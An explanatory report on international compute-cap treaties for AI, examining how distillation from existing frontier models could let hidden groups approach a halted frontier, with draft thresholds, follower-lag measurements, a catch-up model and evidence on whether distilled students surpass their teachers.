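# Compute-cap treaties and the spread of distilled AI capabilities that trail the frontier

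## What a compute cap forbids and what distillation copies

A compute-cap treaty is an international agreement that bans AI training runs above a set amount of computation. No such treaty exists yet, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several. The strictest drafts aim for a halt, a date after which nobody trains an AI model better than the best ones already built. Those best models are the frontier, and once the halt begins they are the capped frontier.

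Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can take far less computation than training the stronger model did, so a small group with a few unregistered chips might manage it even under a treaty that had shut down every large project. Some people consider this tolerable because copies trail the original, and a halted frontier gives the copiers nothing new to copy. Others reply that the models in existence on the day of the halt may already be capable of serious harm, in which case a copy would be dangerous even if it arrived a year later.

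Governments have so far agreed to much less than a cap. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue about advanced AI and an incident channel, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made by AI, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Neither agreement limits training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wrote the most detailed draft treaty. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty puts communication channels between officials early in the sequence and verified limits on training later.

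### Why drafters count operations

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting computation as "an available proxy" for a model's abilities. They would prefer to limit abilities directly, since the danger lies in what a model can do. But nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before someone trains it, so a ban on dangerous abilities would take effect only once the dangerous model existed.

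The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, it performs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the standard case for using this measure. The total correlates with capability and risk, regulators can measure it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it. They also call it an imperfect proxy and recommend it as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Treaty drafters rely on it much more heavily, because they use it to decide which training runs to prohibit.

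A compute cap is workable because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Inspectors can find and count chips, but they cannot do the same for copies of a program. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore states that any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control. In practice, enforcing a cap on training means locating and monitoring hardware.

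Training compute has become a worse proxy for capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. o1 had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to produce each answer. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of advanced science questions and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of the computation used for GPT-4o's initial, general training, so the two models would barely differ in total training operations.

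Methods also improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a cap alone will not pause AI development, even if it is set below the size of ordinary training runs. Better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models that permitted runs can produce.

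### The MIRI draft and its rivals

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run in advance, open its code and data to supervised inspection, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10^22, anyone may train without permission.

Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold below existing models as a buffer against better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, which is above the threshold. They point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped ships they already had.

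A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which covers everything done to a model after its first large run on general data (pretraining). The draft also counts any further training of a model older than the treaty as post-training, however its owner describes it. By mid-2025, somewhere between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many had published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A treaty can't stop people from running those models, but this rule might stop them from making large changes to them.

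Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that a developer who builds on an existing model can reach comparable capabilities with up to ten times less computation. This is a reason to think that a lower limit is needed. The post-training limit happens to be ten times lower than the threshold for the main ban.

The hardware rules measure computing speed in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must move to a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Smaller sets may stay where they are as long as their owners do not network them together or use them for prohibited training. A training run on 16 H100-equivalents would take about two years to reach the compute limit in the main ban.

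Two further provisions are relevant to copying. The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as training methods designed to evade the thresholds. It also lets existing models keep running. Scher and colleagues regard services such as current versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of chips and count continued access to these services as a reason for states to join.

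Other proposals set different thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the MIRI figures with those of three other proposals from 2025: *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. A dash means the proposal gives no figure.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training monitored or licensed above (FLOP) | Post-training | Computing speed banned above (FLOP per second) | Computing speed monitored or licensed above (FLOP per second) |
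|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | banned above 10^23 FLOP | – | 16 H100-equivalents (about 1.6×10^16) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | licence for changes that raise capability | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | – | 10^20 | 10^18 |

The bans differ by a factor of a thousand. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the lowest speed that needs a licence equals about 100 H100s under Miotti's proposal and about 1,000 under Aguirre's, compared with 16 in the MIRI draft. Training a distilled model with 5×10^24 FLOP would clearly break the MIRI rules but would fall below every limit on total training computation in the other three proposals. Miotti's and Aguirre's rules could still require a licence if the cluster were fast enough, and Miotti's could also require one because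 the training raised a model's capability.

### How distillation works

Suppose a group wants a small model that is good at mathematics. It starts with a base model, which has been pretrained to continue text fluently but not trained to follow instructions or reason at length. The group collects, say, 100,000 problems and sends each one to a much stronger model, the teacher, which writes out its working and an answer. The group discards the answers it can tell are wrong and keeps the rest as training data for the small model.

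The base model now becomes the student. A training program takes it through the textbook one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point the program checks how probable the student thought the teacher's next token was, then adjusts the student's weights to make that token a little more probable. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of tokens y_1 to y_T, the quantity that the program drives down is

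loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), summed over t = 1 to T,

where p is the student's probability. Nothing in the formula refers to the inside of the teacher. The text is enough, which is why a copier needs only the access that an ordinary customer has.

DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1. As Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes, the company trained compact models from two other families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, directly on R1's written reasoning.

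Text shows only what the teacher wrote in response to the prompts it received. Someone who has the teacher's weights can also see the probability it gave to every possible next token, query it without limit and without a provider monitoring them, and modify it. For example, if the teacher gave "hence" a probability of 70%, "so" 25% and "but" 5%, someone with only the text would see the chosen word, while someone with the weights could see all three probabilities.

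Those numbers make possible a more efficient method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher grades every token. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, usually gives a single score for a whole attempt. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba's developers reported that on-policy distillation for their Qwen3 models took about a tenth of the chip-hours of reinforcement learning and produced better results.

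Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, call the technique legitimate but accuse Chinese developers of using it to extract the abilities of American models.

Distillation's savings in computation can look very large. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, the language model BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation. But that 3% doesn't include the computation used to train the teacher, and rules based on computation typically don't count it either.

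The MIRI definitions have the same gap. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, so training the student in distillation clearly counts. If the student starts from a base model older than the treaty, inspections begin at 10^22 FLOP and the ban at 10^23. Generating the teacher's outputs is inference, which means running a finished model. This changes no parameters, so it adds nothing to the total, and the treaty lets existing models run. The omitted compute can be large. Epoch AI estimates that generating the machine-written text for phi-4, which was trained on an unusually high share of such text, took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining.

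*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits Pistillo and Villalobos with identifying a related loophole in domestic law. A developer could train a teacher model above the regulated compute threshold, never release it, and sell a distilled student model that falls below the threshold. A treaty that bans the large training run prevents this for new teachers if inspectors can find the run. Developers could still distill the teachers trained before the ban, which make up the frontier under the cap.

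### What it would mean to tolerate copies

A treaty can tolerate hidden distillation without permitting it, as long as the treaty still achieves its purpose when some distillation goes unprevented. Read literally, the MIRI draft makes no allowance for someone who only copies an existing model. It presumes that any unauthorised development over its training limits aims at superintelligence, and MIRI lists possible responses to such an attempt, ranging from trade restrictions to, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action. Whether that presumption is sensible for someone who distils last year's model depends on what the treaty is for, and drafters and governments have at least three aims.

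Scher and colleagues' main reason for a halt is to prevent superintelligence, which they define as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They treat protection against misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical upheaval as further benefits. By this standard, a hidden copy matters to the extent that it brings someone closer to superintelligence, for instance by doing AI research. Their judgement, now sixteen months old, was that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to advance such research much.

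A stricter aim is to keep anyone from passing the capped frontier at all. A model slightly better than every other is not a superintelligence, but whoever trained it has broken the agreement and can now distill other models from it. Because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, the MIRI drafters use this stricter aim as a means of preventing superintelligence, and bind the parties not to "materially advance" toward it. A government that worries mostly about a rival's armed forces might want to hold the frontier in place for its own sake. Finke expects the signatories to have mixed motives, including concerns about rogue AI, failing military deterrence, engineered pandemics and unemployment.

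A cap on training also does not stop people from misusing models that already exist. Scher and colleagues say that governments must control inference as well as training if somebody has already trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm just by running, and that their own draft concentrates on training. They add that inspectors can check for the creation of a new model much more easily than they can check that an old one is doing nothing dangerous.

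The answer may differ for each aim, because each depends on different facts. For superintelligence, much depends on whether copies can speed up AI research. For the capped frontier, it matters whether a student model can surpass its teacher with the amount of computation a hidden group could obtain. For misuse, it matters how dangerous the best models already are when the halt begins, and what defenders manage to do before the copies arrive.

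## How a halt changes the gap between the frontier and its followers

The case for tolerating hidden distillation starts from the fact that a student needs a teacher. It can be written as four steps:

1. A group can distil only from a model that already exists and that the group can query or download.
2. An effective halt stops everyone from training a model better than the capped frontier, so no better teacher appears.
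3. Copying a teacher does not make a student better than the teacher.
4. Therefore nobody can pass the capped frontier by copying alone.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrow, because a group could still copy the best existing model and then improve it with its own research. It also gives no timeline, so it would be true whether copies stayed a year behind the capped frontier forever or almost reached it by the following summer. Experiments are needed to determine whether student models stay below their teachers, but the rest of the argument can be examined on the assumption that they do.

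*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in August 2026, contains similar reasoning about a single country. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. By the same logic, if the leader halts, followers that only copy it should eventually stop advancing too.

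### How followers advance with less computing power

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a developer with a tenth of the frontier's computing power could keep up. The developer can invent better algorithms and improve its data faster than the leaders do. It can also reproduce the leaders' inventions or use their models, mainly by training on the models' outputs (distillation). Only invention gives it a chance of overtaking the frontier, since reproduction and distillation mostly help it catch up.

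Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can fully make up for the shortage while the frontier keeps moving. Inventing new methods takes experiments, which use most of the computing budget at AI companies, so the richer companies have the advantage there too. Reproducing existing work can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But even a company that learned every secret on release day might need three months to train its own version, during which the leaders would pull further ahead.

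Distillation helps followers most. About 4 billion tokens of text were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several times over, which narrows a tenfold compute gap but doesn't close it.

Under a halt, the follower no longer falls further behind during the three months of training, because the treaty forbids the leading developers to advance. Any progress the follower makes narrows the gap. Epoch AI's main test for each method is whether it helps poor developers more than rich ones, and during a halt any method that helps the poor ones passes, since the rich ones can't use it to advance.

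Under a halt, followers eventually run out of things to copy. Once a follower has reproduced every method it can learn about and distilled every teacher model it can reach, it can advance only by inventing new methods. The security of the capped frontier therefore depends on how much a hidden group can invent, which is a good reason for the MIRI draft to restrict research as well as training.

### How far behind followers are today

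Analysts usually measure a follower's lag as the time since a frontier model first reached the follower's score on a set of tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because a published model's score does not change.

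Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale and takes account of how difficult each one is. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares results on this index with results on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. It puts Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, about five months behind the US frontier on Epoch AI's index and about a month and a half behind on the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 was strong at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. It was much weaker at hard mathematics, where it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

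Two groups have measured hacking ability separately. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran its own tests on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed about as well as a Claude model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only about as well as one from November 2025 on longer exercises in simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on a version of Epoch AI's index built for cybersecurity. The table also includes an average that Epoch AI published in May for the leading open-weight models.

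| Follower | Yardstick | Lag | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open weights) | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days | December | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (American, open weights) | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 177 days | December | Raschka |
| Leading open-weight models, average | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months | January to May | Epoch AI |
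| Kimi K3 (Chinese, open weights) | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | July | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open weights) | AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months | July | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (Chinese, open weights) | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months | October | Barry |

So followers are three to seven months behind, depending on the test, but it is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to past lags on the Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero on 3 December. Raschka found a lag of three months on the Progress Index on that date. Dborin didn't take the forecast very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn that every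 benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single fixed set gives a misleading picture of the long run. AISI did find some narrowing in its own field, from a lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models.

None of these models would fit on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up more than a terabyte even in compressed form, while a gaming graphics card holds a few tens of gigabytes. The best model that fits on such a card can't be better than the best open-weight model of any size, so its lag must be at least as long as those in the table, and is probably much longer.

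The lags are also measured between models that the public can use. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. If the leading companies held stronger unreleased models when a halt began, followers would be further behind the capped frontier than these figures suggest.

To judge a halt, a treaty's drafters need to know how long a follower would take to reach a frontier that has stopped. A backward-looking lag doesn't measure this, and scaling01 distinguishes the two. Kimi K3 was about five months behind looking backward, but scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would need 8.6 to 11 months from the release of Mythos Preview to match it. The forward figure is longer because American models had been improving faster on Epoch AI's index.

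The projection by scaling01 may be too long. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro seven months after Mythos Preview appeared, and on the Progress Index it has already passed Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rated almost level with Mythos Preview. But the Progress Index has rated Moonshot's models more favorably than Epoch AI's index has. More importantly, scaling01 extended a trend from years in which the leaders kept releasing new models for followers to copy. A halt would end that supply, and the followers would presumably slow down.

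### From lag to catch-up time

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how much followers might slow down. The model has a leader and a follower, with a gap G between their levels of capability. The follower advances through its own research, at a speed a, and through diffusion, which covers everything it picks up from the leader. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month, so the follower moves faster when it is far behind and has more to learn from the leader.

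Suppose that the leader halts when the gap is G₀. From then on the gap shrinks at the follower's full speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

This equation has the solution

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when G reaches zero. Setting G(t) to zero and solving for the time gives

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

T* is the catch-up time, and u is the ratio of the follower's gains from diffusion to its gains from its own research at the moment of the halt.

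To connect this with the lags that analysts measure, suppose that the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt. It was then moving at a speed of a + δG₀, so it was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio of catch-up time to lag is close to 1 for a follower that relies almost entirely on its own research, and it rises without limit as the follower relies more on diffusion. A six-month lag takes 12 months to close when the ratio is 2, which requires u ≈ 3.9 and δ ≈ 0.13. About 80% of the follower's progress then comes from diffusion.

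Suppose that before the halt the follower is six units of capability behind the leader and gains one unit a month, about 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader kept going, the gap would stay at six units, diffusion would continue at full strength, and the follower would reach the leader's starting position in six months. If the leader stops, diffusion weakens as the gap closes. After six months the follower is still 1.9 units behind and moving at less than half its original speed, and by the time it catches up it is gaining only 0.2 units a month. It closes the first half of the gap in just under four months and the second half in more than eight.

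A small hidden group would do far less research than a national AI industry, so the next table reduces a, first to a tenth and then to zero, while keeping the same starting gap and δ. It shows how much of the original gap remains.

| Months after the halt | Own research as in the example | A tenth of that research | No research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 59% | 66% | 67% |
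| 6 | 31% | 44% | 45% |
| 12 | 0% | 18% | 20% |
| 18 | follower ahead | 7% | 9% |
| 24 | follower ahead | 2% | 4% |

A follower that does a tenth of the research needs about 28 months to catch up. One that does no research never fully catches up, however long the halt lasts, but it still closes half of the gap in about five months and 90% in about 17.

### A ceiling, but a fading lag

The last column of that table illustrates the argument for tolerance. A group that only copies approaches the capped frontier but never passes it. A halt therefore puts a ceiling on the capability anyone can reach by copying, but it doesn't preserve the lag. While the frontier is moving, each new model restores the leaders' advantage, and copies stay several months behind more or less indefinitely. After a halt, no new model restores that advantage, and the copies get closer to the ceiling.

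People who say that copies "trail the frontier" may mean that copies can't surpass the best models, or that they take time to match them. The ceiling is enough for a treaty meant to stop anyone from going beyond today's best models, and a shrinking lag does no harm. But the ceiling doesn't prevent misuse of today's best models, because copies can still match them. The lag only delays that misuse, and under a halt the leaders will no longer renew the delay by building more capable models.

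Gan's formula also shows that restricting research and restricting diffusion have different effects when the restrictions are severe. Small cuts have similar effects, since reducing either one by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the 12-month catch-up time. But a follower that loses all access to the leader's models and methods can still catch up through its own research. In the example, it would cover six units at 0.2 units a month and take about 30 months. A follower that keeps its access but loses its research never catches up. Maintaining the ceiling therefore requires preventing research, because cutting off access only delays followers.

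Actual distillation won't follow such a smooth curve. A group might have its student within weeks, after which the student may stop improving because it is too small to hold everything the teacher can do. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. The figures of five months and 17 months therefore show how the process slows down, but they are poor guides to any particular project.

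The ceiling for distilled models may also be lower than the capped frontier. A copier can learn only from models it can access, so if a company keeps its best model for its own staff, distillation can take outsiders only as far as the best publicly available model. Publicly available models could still be distilled from under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

### What happens when computing power keeps growing

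In the example above, the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed. In his main calculations, Gan instead supposes that each country's stock of chips doubles every six months during the halt, and that quadrupling the computing power devoted to research doubles the speed of research. Both countries obey the agreement at first, but at some point the follower secretly starts to advance again.

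The longer a follower complies with the agreement before breaking it, the less time it then needs to reach the frozen frontier. It needs 12 months if it breaks the agreement on the first day, 8.6 months if it does so after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same during compliance, but by the time the follower breaks the agreement, it has more chips to close that gap with.

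The simple formula explains why, since doubling a halves u, and a smaller u means a shorter catch-up time. The formula can also be used with other growth rates. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, which is slower than Gan assumes. The first three columns of figures below apply the formula with the follower's larger research speed, held constant during the catch-up. The last column comes from Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during that time.

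| Months of compliance before the breach | Catch-up time, chips fixed | Chips double every 9 months | Chips double every 6 months | Gan's full model, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| 24 | 12 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

The column for fixed chips comes closest to describing a hidden cluster, because a group that has to stay hidden can't double its hardware every few months. The other columns describe a state that keeps building monitored data centres and later uses them for forbidden training. A treaty could slow such a state's progress by limiting the construction of data centres as well as their use.

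Gan also asks when two governments would stick to such an agreement. Each side must pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, and this costs more as catch-up time falls, because inspectors have less time to catch a cheat. In his main example, the governments are willing to pay as long as catching up would take at least 6.9 months, which holds until month 18.9 of the halt. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the governments never sign. Gan's figures for how much the governments value winning and surviving are illustrative, so the months are not forecasts.

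The same calculations include a case in which the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month halt without responding. The follower passes the frozen frontier, but it then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. Once the leader restarts, it retakes the lead and is still the first to build an AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. In this scenario, passing the capped frontier is a serious breach only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government could use it before the other side recovers.

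### Where the 12 months comes from

Gan wrote the paper to test Plan A, a proposal set out as a long scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. The group thinks superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

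The numbers in Gan's model come from the AI Futures Project's August proposals for domestic regulation. The group estimates that the American lead over China is about four to eight months and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted alone. It doesn't show a calculation, but its reason is that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

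Gan's 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, not a finding. He also took the lag as given, then calculated how much diffusion would be needed for both to be true. The resulting 80% is quite sensitive to the lag. With the same 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58%. Nobody has measured the true share. If Chinese developers owed all their progress to their own research, Gan calculates that they would catch a halted leader in six months, with no extra time.

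Diffusion in this model is also much broader than distillation, covering published papers, stolen algorithms and anything else that passes from leader to follower. Plan A would make AI research transparent, which would make cheating easier to notice but also give followers more to learn from. The MIRI draft would restrict the research itself, so there would be fewer new findings to leak. Distillation from existing models could continue under either plan unless someone restricts access to those models.

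Gan's follower is a rival state. Its own research is equivalent to what it could do with 1.7% of the leader's computing power, which is small for a country but would be enormous for a group hiding a few dozen chips. The scenario also begins when models can automate the engineering side of AI research, which they can't do yet, and research then speeds up tenfold as the models improve. A hidden group working with today's models would get less help from them, so its own research would probably add much less than that of Gan's follower.

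A hidden group can download the best open-weight model on the day of the halt, before it has trained anything, if it has the hardware to run the model. Had the halt come on 3 December 2026, that model would have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best public model on the Progress Index. Moonshot had already done the most compute-intensive part of the catching up, with a large company's resources and no treaty restricting it. The group would have to close only the remaining three-month gap by distillation, and it would have the whole length of the halt to do so.

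## Whether distilled students stay below their teachers

The argument for tolerating hidden distillation assumes that a student doesn't surpass its teacher. The evidence on this has changed a good deal since 2023, as base models improved and developers began training students further after distillation.

### Copies of ChatGPT

In early 2023 several teams reported that cheap imitations of ChatGPT were nearly as good as the original. To check, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained their own imitations in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They used base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, about 70 paid raters judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

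On tests with definite answers, the models trained to imitate ChatGPT did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. The imitation models wrote fluently and confidently but got facts wrong, and raters without specialist knowledge often missed the errors.

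Training on narrower data worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 on this test and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the general conversations lowered the base model's score to 15, while training on the 6,000 examples raised it to 27, closing about two thirds of the gap with ChatGPT.

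Gudibande and colleagues' explanation is that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, and that a small amount of later training mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. They thought that copies were "roughly upper-bounded" by the model they imitate, and found that a better base model improved a copy much more than extra imitation data did. In 2023 the available base models were far weaker than ChatGPT, so this was good news for anyone hoping to stop copying. A hidden group today could start from a base model much closer to its teacher, if it had the hardware to train one.

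### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's students started from better base models and learned from much richer text, since R1 writes out its reasoning at length. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company generated 800,000 examples with R1 and trained six Qwen and Llama models on them. It did not use reinforcement learning on the students, so their scores roughly measure what copying alone can do.

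The tests in the table are AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students; MATH-500, easier mathematics problems; GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions; and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Scores are percentages for a single attempt. GPT-4o, which was not trained in long reasoning, is included for comparison.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
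|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | not public | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

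Every student scored below R1 on every test, but the larger ones came close. The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters and reached 91% of R1's AIME score and 87% of its scores in science and programming.

Small students lost far more on some tests than on others. The smallest reached 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 26% on LiveCodeBench. It easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but fell well short of it on science questions, which depend more on knowledge. MATH-500 is too easy to separate the good models, so someone who looked only at that test would conclude that distillation loses almost nothing.

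These student models are now old. Epoch AI's database entry *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B* lists a score of 64% on GPQA Diamond for the 32-billion-parameter student, compared with 96% for the best model on that test.

### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, mostly from Apple, looked for a formula that predicts how well a student model will perform. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Each student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just from its text.

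They judged each model by its loss, the average of −log p per token, on ordinary text that it hadn't seen. A loss of 2.3, for example, means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 10%. Lower is better. The formula for the student's loss is

L_S = L_T + M × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

where L_T is the teacher's loss on the same text, N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants that the team fitted to its experiments. The bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so a student with unlimited size and data would end up at its teacher's loss. The teacher's own size doesn't appear, because it affected the student only through L_T.

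The factor M stands for how hard the teacher is to imitate:

M = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary pretraining on the same amount of text, and the other letters are positive constants. M rises as the teacher improves, so a better teacher lowers the first term of the student's loss and raises the second. For a weak student, the increase eventually outweighs the decrease.

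In an example with invented numbers, a small student has three possible teachers, with losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2. The second term adds 0.10 with the weakest teacher, 0.15 with the middle one and 0.40 with the strongest. The student's loss is then 2.70, 2.55 or 2.60, so it learns most from the middle teacher.

Researchers call this the capacity gap. It depends on training as well as size, because a student with a larger training budget can make use of a better teacher, according to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026). The survey adds that the formula covers pretraining on web text and doesn't carry over directly to on-policy distillation, where the student's own attempts change as it learns. But a similar effect occurs there. In the experiments in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned least from the highest-scoring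 teacher.

A hidden group can get around the capacity gap by choosing a weaker teacher, but that doesn't help it reach the capped frontier. If a small student learns best from a mediocre teacher, even its best performance will be below that teacher's.

Under the formula, a student's loss is always higher than its teacher's because all the constants are positive. Busbridge and colleagues nevertheless saw some capable students finish with a lower loss than the weaker teachers they learned from, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation. This exception is minor for a treaty's purposes. The team also found that distillation never beats ordinary pretraining if the student has enough data and computation, so a student that surpasses a weak teacher could have reached the same level without one.

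### How students pass their teachers

The clearest cases of students passing their teachers involve reinforcement learning after distillation. The trainers give the student problems whose answers a program can check, let it try each one many times, and make the successful attempts more likely. The teacher has no part in this stage. Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes doing this with LN-Ultra, the largest model in its family. Training on examples from stronger models brought LN-Ultra close to R1. Reinforcement learning then raised its GPQA score above R1's, to the highest of any open model at the time.

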